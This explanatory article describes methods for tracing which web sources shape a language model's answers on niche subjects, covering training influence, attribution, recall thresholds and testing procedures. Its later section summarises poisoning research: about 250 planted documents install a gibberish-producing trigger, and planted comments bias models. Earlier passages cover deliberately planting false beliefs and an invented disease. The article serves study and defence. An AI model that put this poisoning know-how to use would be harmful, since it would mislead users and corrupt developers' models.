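# Tracing which web sources dominate a language model's beliefs about niche subjects

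## What it means for a source to dominate a model's belief

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its information from its training text, an enormous collection of documents that are mostly web pages. Many models can also search the web while they answer. An answer about a well-documented subject draws on thousands of pages by different people, so no single page matters much. When a subject is thinly documented, the answer may depend on one website, author or search result, and the reader usually has no way of knowing. Tracing the source means finding that site, author or page and showing that the answer depends on it.

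In a small test in January 2026, the Guardian put just over a dozen questions to ChatGPT, which was running on OpenAI's month-old model GPT-5.2. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by a language model, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The citations appeared in answers about Iran's political institutions, the Basij paramilitary force, the ownership of influential foundations, and Sir Richard Evans, the historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving, but not in answers about heavily covered subjects such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the January 6 Capitol attack. A question about media bias against Donald Trump also drew no Grokipedia citation, according to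 Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*.

Grokipedia is a small site by most measures. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an undated count by the marketing firm Ahrefs, Law found that AI answers cited it about 356,000 times and Wikipedia 24.9 million times, a ratio of 1 to 70. Its influence is mainly on niche subjects. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, says it is good at finding details from remote parts of the internet, which may be why it has pages on subjects that few other sites cover. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared the two encyclopedias in *What did Elon change?* and found much of Grokipedia's text highly derivative of Wikipedia, but with many more citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* that the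 site stopped reviewing proposed edits in April 2026 without telling anyone.

A dozen questions chosen by journalists cannot establish how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, and the result applies only to the month of the test. By February, Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) was relaying reports that the site was losing visibility in both Google and ChatGPT. Citing a page also doesn't prove that an answer depends on it. One answer, about the Iranian state's links to the telecom operator MTN-Irancell, came close to showing dependence because ChatGPT repeated stronger allegations than Wikipedia contains.

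### Two routes from a source to an answer

The older way for a source to shape a model's beliefs is through training. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine a model's output. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training program then checks the probability given to the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Repeating this over the whole collection of training text stores facts as well as grammar in the parameters, because knowing where a treaty was signed helps predict the next word of a sentence about it.

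The *loss* measures how badly a prediction went. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a passage reads "the bell was cast in Ghent" and the model gives "Ghent" a probability of 0.02. The loss is 3.9. At a probability of 0.05 it would be 3.0, and at certainty it would be zero. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter, and each number tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

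θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient and η for the step size. Practical training programs refine this rule, but each passage still adjusts the parameters slightly to make the model better at predicting that passage.

Training adjusts the same set of parameters for every passage, and no record remains of which passage changed which parameter. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages, going through them twice, which is a modest scale by commercial standards. Tens of thousands of passages adjust the parameters in the same direction for a famous fact, while a handful of pages may account for all of the adjustment for an obscure one. A model's knowledge in the weights is what it can state after training without being given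 a document.

The newer route leaves the weights alone. A web-searching model sends a query to a search engine, receives pages, and writes its answer with the text of those pages in front of it, next to the user's question. The prediction works as before, except that the model now has more to go on. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, cover both routes with one expression, which in slightly simplified form is

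P(*y* | *x*, *E*, *T*, θ)

This is the probability of answer *y*, given the question *x*, the retrieved material *E*, the training text *T* and the parameters θ learned from *T*. A website can appear in *T*, *E*, or both. When the model does not search, *E* is empty.

In the Grokipedia case, the citations almost certainly came from search rather than training. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.2*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, and Grokipedia went online on 27 October. OpenAI also told the Guardian that the model searches the web for a broad range of sources. Most cases are harder to settle. Wikipedia's text is much older than the cutoff, and Grokipedia shares a good deal of it, so where the two encyclopedias agree, an answer that cites Grokipedia might owe just as much to Wikipedia pages from training. Silvello (2026) notes in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*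 that an answer often draws on several sources at once, and that the page a model cites may not be the one it relied on. Readers are unlikely to notice, since Silvello also cites research in which people over-trusted answers with citations even when the citations were random.

### Belief, source and dominance

"Belief" is shorthand here for a claim that appears consistently in a model's answers when a question is reworded or repeated. Repetition matters because a model's output is partly random, so a single answer may be a fluke. The word implies nothing about consciousness.

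Some researchers apply a stricter standard for belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states represented the claim as they do true statements. They compared several ways of planting claims. When they put the claim in the model's instructions, the model used it readily but often abandoned it under pressure. When they trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents consistent with the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, it usually kept the claim, even when a second model argued against it. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows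 an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

The looser definition is more practical for tracing because anyone can apply it without access to a model's internals. But the experiment suggests that how a claim reaches a model affects how easily it can be overturned. A claim from a page in the model's context is probably easier to overturn than one in its weights, although instructions and search results are not quite the same thing.

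A niche subject is one on which the web holds few independent documents. The research literature usually uses the term "long-tail knowledge", but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no agreed definition of it, and many studies simply count how often a fact occurs. If four hundred pages repeat one press release, the claim is frequent, but there is still only one account of it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on facts for which the web reports two different answers. The models recalled both answers 38.7% of the time for people, organisations and events, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products and services. In the last two fields, they mostly recovered only one of the two answers (55.6% and 62.1% of the time). Vote counts and product prices matter to many people, but the paper suggests that they get less coverage in the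 text that models learn from. These figures show models settling on one account where two exist, but they don't prove that one site was responsible for any given answer.

A source is the site, author or organisation behind a set of pages. It is *dominant* for a belief if removing it would change or erase that belief while removing the others would not. It is *unrepresentative* if its account differs from what informed people would say or from the literature on the subject, whether or not it is dominant.

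Suppose there are a dozen web pages about a quarry railway. Only the county record society's site gives the year the line closed, 1911, which the society took from the company's own minutes. A model trained on these pages answers "1911", but a model retrained without the society's site no longer gives the date. The society's site is therefore dominant, and it is also right. An enthusiast's site says the line carried passengers, which no historian of the railway accepts. The model says it did not, and would say so with or without the enthusiast's pages, so that site is unrepresentative but has no effect on the answer. An investigator who looked for the oddest site would wrongly identify the enthusiast's as dominant and miss the society's.

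The troublesome case is a source that is both. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created one on purpose. In early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one preprint included a statement that it was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease as intriguing and relatively rare, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention the disease. The four documents, on two websites, amounted to one source because one team wrote them all, and nothing else on the web could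 have supplied the claim. The answers appeared within weeks of publication, so the claim more likely reached the chatbots through search than through training.

A source can become less dominant over time. Other scientists went on to cite the bixonimania preprints, and the condition now has a Wikipedia page, so removing the original four texts would no longer remove every mention of it. Two sites can also be dominant as a pair when neither is dominant alone, because a model may keep a belief that both support if only one of them is removed. Counting the sites separately makes sense if each did its own research, but it is badly misleading if one copied the other, in which case they should count as a single source.

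### Text that supports an answer and text that caused it

"Attribution" has two meanings in this field, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, named them *corroborative* attribution, which finds text that supports an answer, and *contributive* attribution, which finds the text that caused the model to give it.

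They define both scores for a document *s* and an answer, or part of an answer, *z*. The corroborative score is 1 if *s* supports *z* and 0 if it does not. Support may mean that *s* contains the same words, a fair paraphrase, or a statement that implies *z*. This score does not depend on the model, so even a document the model never encountered can qualify. The contributive score, between 0 and 1, compares a particular model *M* with a counterfactual model trained on the same text without *s*.

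Most methods compare the two models by their loss on the answer, which is easy to estimate but reveals little about meaning. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the answers themselves. In their example, a model asked for the moon's diameter replies "3,475 kilometers". If the model without *s* replies "3,475,000 meters", then *s* did not contribute, because the claim is unchanged. If it replies "At least 3,000 kilometers", then *s* did contribute, because the exact figure is missing. The definition of a dominant source applies this stricter test to everything that a site or author has published. The test also applies to search, where one asks the model the same question with the page left out and checks whether it makes the same claim.

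Chang and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of attribution differ. Their model correctly completed the sentence "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". They then scored all 365 million training passages for influence on that answer. The top passage was about a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor of political science in California, and did not contain the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model guesses from associations, for instance between names and nationalities. A first name that is common in Ethiopia would be enough to suggest the capital. A person who found a page stating where Shumye died could easily have credited that page with the model's answer, even though a passage about another man with the same first name had more influence on it.

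The same split appeared across about 5,400 facts. Keyword search returned a supporting passage in its top ten results for 84.5% of them, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. But when the researchers trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved passage, passages from the influence method raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those from keyword search. The two kinds of attribution moved closer together as models grew and trained on more text, so the gap may be smaller in today's much larger systems.

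The Shumye case raises the possibility that a claim has no source at all. Among 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, Chang and colleagues found passages supporting its answer for only 28.5%, and many of those answers were correct alternatives (Ricky Gervais, for example, is both an actor and a comedian). Most of the rest looked like guesses from partial information. A model's strange statement about a niche subject is therefore weak evidence that a website made the same claim.

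An investigator first establishes that the model holds the belief and whether it searched the web. If it did, the retrieved pages are the likely sources, which the investigator can easily test by withholding them. If the claim comes from the model's weights, the investigator searches the training text for documents that contain it, scores documents for their influence, and then checks the result, ideally by retraining the model without the suspected source. Silvello considers this second approach realistic only for open models with documented training text. Once the attribution holds up, the investigator can measure how few sources there are and how far they differ from informed opinion, and decide whether anything needs correcting.

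## Estimate how many documents a belief needs

A model rarely learns to state a fact reliably from a single mention on one web page. An investigator who knows roughly how many documents a belief needs can judge whether a suspected source could have produced it. The number depends on how varied the wording is, how often the fact recurs during training, and whether other documents contradict it.

### Document counts and recall

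In an early attempt at this estimate, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and public training text, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the obscure questions were not simply harder.

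To test for cause, Kandpal and colleagues ran a removal test, which means retraining a model without certain text. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. The two models hardly differed on questions with few documents, because the first model could seldom answer those either. A removal test can therefore detect a source only if the model held the belief to begin with.

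These counts are rough. Of the 300 documents the researchers read, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% were partly relevant. The counts were strongly correlated across five text collections (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. If two companies' models give the same answer about a niche subject, they may therefore have learned it from the same few pages.

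*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did a similar count for OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using copies of the model saved at many points during training. It tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the chance of correct recall was 0.93. For English, a cut-off of 108 documents best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly.

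The cut-off of 108 documents is a weak estimate of how many a belief needs. The model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so guessing that it recalls everything would have scored nearly as well. The cut-off misclassified roughly 215 facts. The model recalled only 7 of these, from fewer than 108 documents each, and missed the rest even though each had at least 108. The best cut-offs for other languages ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed a smaller model through training, also found that frequent facts are easier to recall, but concluded that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

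Recent models store far more facts than they can readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Models stored rare facts at rates only a few percentage points below popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

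So a model may produce a rare claim only when a question echoes the source's wording. That is not yet a belief by the definition used here, but it is a useful clue to where the claim came from. The high storage figures probably overstate how much models store about niche subjects, since developers tend to favour Wikipedia when choosing training text.

### Memorised text and usable knowledge

A model can recite a page and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost word for word. Then they trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it would learn the format, and asked the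 same questions about the other half. It answered 9.7% correctly, and more than half of that accuracy came from birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times did no better.

The results changed completely when the same facts appeared in different forms:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
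| With translation into French | about 40% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li then examined the model's internal states to find out why. When the model had trained on single biographies, a simple classifier could identify a person's employer from those states with only about 2% accuracy until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the sentences before it. A question that gives only the person's name does not reproduce those sentences. When the biographies varied, only the name stayed constant, so the model linked the employer to the name. The classifier could then identify all six facts almost as soon as the name appeared.

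A model is more likely to learn a fact from a single web page than the 9.7% figure suggests, because ordinary training text includes many descriptions of the same people and many questions with answers. Both features helped in the experiments. Training on varied biographies of some people, whom the researchers called celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one biography. Mixing questions and answers into training from the start raised accuracy on single biographies to 86.6%.

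In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used more realistic material. They invented events and had a language model write them up as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media feeds, along with a structured fact sheet for each event. They then trained existing models further on data in which 5% of the samples were fictional. The models quickly memorised the fact sheets, but training on them improved answers to multiple-choice questions less than training on the varied documents did. The fact sheets were a much smaller set and were repeated far more often, so the comparison isn't clean. Scores also rose on questions about events the models had never trained on, so some of the improvement came from the general style of the fictional text. Still, the results agree with the biography experiments that memorising a text doesn't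 guarantee a model can use the information in it.

### Why rare facts fade

Each time a model trains on a fact, the fact becomes a little more probable, and then training on other text wears the gain away. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched this happen step by step. (This is a different Chang from the one who scored 365 million passages for influence.) They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into OLMo's ordinary training text and measured the probability of the facts after every step. If *R* is the fraction of the gain that remains, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two numbers of steps since the last peak, then

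*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) ≈ *a* · log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

The constant *a* measures how fast the fact fades. The loss depends on the ratio of the two times, so the fact fades as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, and most of the fading comes early.

When the researchers inserted ten identical copies of a passage, each copy gave a larger boost than a paraphrase did, but the gain faded faster. By the end of the test, the facts were about equally probable with either method. Midway through OLMo's training, *a* was 0.25 for exact copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when the test sentence came from the passage. The difference was smaller late in training, and it disappeared for reworded test sentences. So exact copies do help, and their main weakness is that, as in the biography experiments, the model cannot apply what it has memorised.

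Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that rare facts have a "learnability threshold". If a fact appears so rarely in training that the model loses each gain before the next encounter, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. This is an extrapolation from their curves, and it is in tension with Calderon and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in their test. Model size may partly explain the difference, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo gained more from each encounter than the 1-billion-parameter version.

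Common facts overwrite rare ones. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a fact's average pull on the parameters is proportional to its frequency, so steady updates from common material swamp the occasional update from a rare fact. The model is often left with a generic guess, for example that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that a small model trained on artificial biographies first learned the general pattern of answers, then stopped improving for a while before learning facts about individuals. When it began to answer correctly about people it had encountered, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it hadn't. When they trained the model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned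 much about the new ones.

During training, a model can learn a niche fact, lose it, and then give a confident guess instead. So *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of the number of times the model has encountered a fact, rather than looking for a single moment of learning.

How well a model retains a fact also depends on the wording of later training text. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a fixed statement, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% when they used 24 varied examples per fact. In a follow-up experiment, they changed how they taught one fact independently of how they taught the ten facts after it. Using varied examples for the later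 facts raised retention of the earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, while how they taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.

The model also forgot less than its answers indicated. In 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, it kept a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's probability. These were updates to an already trained model, so the rates do not carry over to a full training run. But a model may have learned a site's claim even if it never mentions it.

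### How one source becomes many documents

Suppose the record society's page on the quarry railway is the only original account of when the line closed. Mirrors (complete copies of a site at another address) and scraped copies repeat its wording exactly. Developers usually remove many exact duplicates before training, and the remaining copies add repetition but no variety. A newspaper paraphrase or a chatbot summary adds much more, because it states the same fact in different words and a different order. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, five varied versions of each biography accounted for most of the improvement, although the model trained on them many times.

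Translation is another form of rewording. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo recalled some facts that were rare in a language such as Catalan because they were common in English. The effect was limited and mostly involved relations between named things. An investigator who searches only in the language of the question could still miss the page the fact came from.

Some rewordings never appear on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to have a small model rewrite rare but important text before training, and they note that this model need not know anything about the subject. A developer who follows this advice could turn the society's page into a dozen differently worded documents. A web search would find only the original page, even though the developer's model had been trained on all twelve rewordings. The rewordings would make that model more likely to recall the closing date, but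 they would still amount to one source, and if the page gave the wrong year, all of them would probably repeat it.

### When documents contradict each other

One might hope that training favours the correct account when documents disagree. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared twice in the training text, once solved correctly and once with an error. In one version the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, so the wrong answers formed a coherent system. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version and measured

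share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false)]

where the sum covers every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced. A model that simply copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The sum is necessary because such a model, faced with ten equally likely wrong answers, would give each of them 5%. If one compared the correct answer with only one of the ten, the model would seem to favour the truth by ten to one.

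Against random errors, the correct answer got 59.0% of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters, but no more than its expected share in smaller models. Against the coherent false rule, it got between 43.5% and 48.8%, falling below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In further tests of models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer kept a small advantage over random errors but had none over the coherent rule.

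The likely reason is that training rewards prediction regardless of truth. The model cannot predict a random error from the problem, but a false rule makes the wrong answer as predictable as the right one. Krestnikov first proposed a more specific mechanism, in which a false system's disadvantage grows with the length of its description, but withdrew it after control experiments failed to support it. One false rule of a different design did lose some probability to the correct answer, so coherence is not the whole explanation.

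When two accounts are both coherent, the model tends to favour the more common one. It favoured the false system in 72% of comparisons when that system supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. The same lack of filtering appeared when Krestnikov consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo in Wikipedia paragraphs.

On a niche subject, a model could therefore believe one enthusiast's consistent but mistaken history over a correct site with fewer pages. Scattered slips by many careless writers would do less harm because they don't agree with one another. This is an extrapolation from small models and mostly mathematical text. Large models can also draw on related knowledge, which is probably why Slocum and colleagues could not get a model to keep believing claims that contradict basic physics. But a wrong closing date for a quarry railway contradicts nothing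 else the model has learned. Conflicts among pages retrieved during a web search are different because the model then has the competing texts in its context.

### What planted documents can and cannot tell

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to teach them to produce gibberish after an artificial trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

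Teaching a model a belief involves obstacles that teaching it an artificial trigger does not. The name of a real person or place appears in other documents, which may teach the model a different answer, while the trigger doesn't appear in ordinary text. A belief also has to survive rewording, while a trigger only has to work in one exact form. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, phrases that merely resembled the trigger did not set off the behaviour, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

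*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested something closer to a belief by using planted public comments to make models favour one named entity over another. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a 65-million-parameter model favoured the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without them. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shrank the difference from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the original effect. A few documents may therefore influence the underlying model without changing much of what the assistant tells users.

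### A rule of thumb

One source can plausibly establish a belief in a model's weights if a few dozen or more differently worded training documents repeat its account and no rival account appears in comparable numbers. The model may store a fact from a single page with no copies, but usually not firmly enough to state it however the question is phrased.

The estimate of "a few dozen" documents starts from the OLMo cut-off of 108 documents for English. Only about a third of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked contained the answer, which reduces 108 to roughly 36. This estimate combines results from two different sets of questions, and the cut-off was a poor predictor, so the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. The largest current models may need fewer documents, and exact copies probably count for less than rewordings. None of this applies when the model searches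 the web, because a single retrieved page can then be enough.

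## Establish what the model says and whether it searched the web

A trace usually starts with a single odd answer. The answer may be a fluke, a guess, a claim from a page the model had just retrieved, or a belief in its weights. To find out which, an investigator has to repeat the question many times in different words, both with and without web search.

### Ask the question several ways

About five wordings of the question are enough to start with. None should contain the suspected claim, because the model may just agree with it. Some can ask for the fact indirectly. For example, instead of asking for a country's official language, *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes an invented traveller who has to fill in government forms there and asks which language the traveller should use.

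Multiple-choice questions are useful when the model fails to answer an open one. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that models that could not produce an answer could often pick it out of four options. After correcting for lucky guesses, it found 7.6 such cases for every complete failure in English and 2.6 in Chinese. But a multiple-choice question shows the model the claim, so a correct choice suggests only that the model has stored the fact, not that it would state it unprompted.

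The investigator should ask the model each wording of the question about thirty times, each time in a new conversation with memory of earlier chats switched off. If all thirty answers agree, the model probably gives that answer at least 90% of the time, since a model that gave it exactly 90% of the time would produce thirty in a row only about 4% of the time. Recording each date, name, number and cause separately helps, because the date can stay the same across samples while the cause changes.

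Leaving out the search tool turns search off more reliably than telling the model not to use it. The investigator should then run the whole set again with web search on, check that the model searched, and save the pages it retrieved.

A claim that appears only with search on probably comes from the retrieved pages. If it appears only with search off, it comes from the weights or from guesswork, and the pages have replaced it in the other run. A claim that appears in both runs is harder to trace, because the model can produce it without search but may still take it from a page when search is on.

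### Separate beliefs from guesses

A model can give the same answer every time and still be guessing. For example, with no information about a person called Kye Ji-Su, it may consistently answer "South Korea" because the name looks Korean. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) describes how to separate such answers from real recall in three older models, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2.

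The researchers gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and kept only completions of the right type, such as a place name. They counted a completion as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the sentence, and as guesswork otherwise. To collect examples of heuristics, they used artificially generated names, so that the model could not have memorised the answers, and kept the confident completions that a surface cue could explain. The cue might be the origin of a person's name, an overlap between the words of the question and the answer, or a tendency to complete "was born in" with "London" whoever the subject is. A completion counted as exact recall if it was confident, correct and free of these cues, and if its subject was popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised the fact.

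Saynova and colleagues also looked at 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on heuristics and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorised.

Two of their criteria don't suit niche subjects. Hardly anything on a niche subject is popular on Wikipedia, and requiring a correct answer would exclude false beliefs, which a trace may well concern. The researchers also found that their filters missed some cases and could not detect cues in the names of things other than people. Using invented entities avoids most of these problems.

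### Subtract what the model infers from a name

The investigator asks the same questions about several invented entities of the same kind and compares the answers. For any detail,

excess = share of answers about the real entity − share of answers about the invented entities

where each share is the proportion of answers that include the detail. If a model gives a real chapel and three invented chapels the same denomination equally often, the excess is zero, and the model is probably inferring the denomination from the word "chapel" or from the region.

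*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) pairs each real person with up to four control names. One keeps the first name, one keeps the surname, one differs from the full name by one edit, and one is unrelated but matches the person's region and gender. Together they show which part of a name produces an answer. For example, a model seems to have inferred "Addis Ababa" from Alemayehu Shumye's Ethiopian first name, so the control with the same first name would probably have produced the same answer.

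An invented entity is useful only if it is absent from the training text. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, checked this for the Pythia models, which were trained only on The Pile, an open text collection. They had another language model invent names with similar backgrounds to the real ones, such as Australian-sounding names to replace an Australian cyclist's. For each of eight kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and company headquarters, they took 1,000 names, half of them real, and used the phrase-counting tool infini-gram to count how often each appeared in The Pile. Depending on the kind of fact, the median count was 112 to 1,989 for real names and 0 to 2 for invented ones.

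A median of 2 means that some invented names occurred, and the researchers checked only a sample. Names of people matched real text most often, as expected, since almost any plausible name belongs to somebody. If a model's training text is secret, the best substitute for searching it is an exact-phrase web search for each invented name.

The Pythia models usually gave specific answers about the invented entities anyway. Even when Srinivas and colleagues offered a choice between a vague but true completion, such as "his hometown", and a specific false one, the larger models assigned a higher probability to the specific one. Pythia models are trained only to predict text, without the assistant training that might have taught them to answer "I don't know".

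Some invented names are easier to guess from than others. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people and their work, fictional people scored no more than 0.02, but fictional research papers scored 0.06 because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic. The researchers subtracted that baseline when they compared papers. A name can also sound fake, so *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares obvious inventions such as "Karvistan" with real places that are obscure or sound made up, such as Nauru and Vanuatu. An investigator should include a few obscure real entities too, because a model may decline to answer about a name it has never encountered but guess about one it half recognises. Testing only invented names would then make guessing look rarer than it is.

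### Allow for how often the model guesses

Models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, and models answer each one once, in their own words and without tools. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it could not answer correctly.

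*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), from late October, reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate can change abruptly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

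The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. It was therefore right in about 93% of the answers it gave. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports 39% accuracy and a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at launch, which means GPT-5 was right in only about 44% of the answers it gave.

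A confident answer about a niche subject is therefore better evidence of a belief when it comes from Carbon than from a model that guesses half the time. But the test counts a false claim the same way whether the model learned it from a bad website or made it up on the spot. That difference is crucial for a trace, and only repeated questions and invented controls can begin to show it.

### Test the neighbouring facts

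A model's belief can be weak even if it gives the same answer thirty times. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

They proposed a score that also takes in related facts. For a claim about who held an office, the neighbouring questions might concern that person's career or the organisation's history. If *p*₀ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for *m* neighbouring questions, then

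score = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

If the model always answers the main question correctly and answers three neighbouring questions correctly 90%, 90% and 20% of the time, the score is about 0.55. The score drops to zero if the model always gets any one of the neighbouring questions wrong, so one badly chosen question can make the score useless.

Xu and colleagues applied the score to 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each, sampling every neighbouring question ten times. Among facts that the models answered with perfect consistency, accuracy fell less on those with high scores when other agents supplied misleading answers or information. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top 35% of facts and by 28.8% for the bottom 35%. Three other models showed similar gaps, and the gap did not shrink with model size in the Qwen2.5 series.

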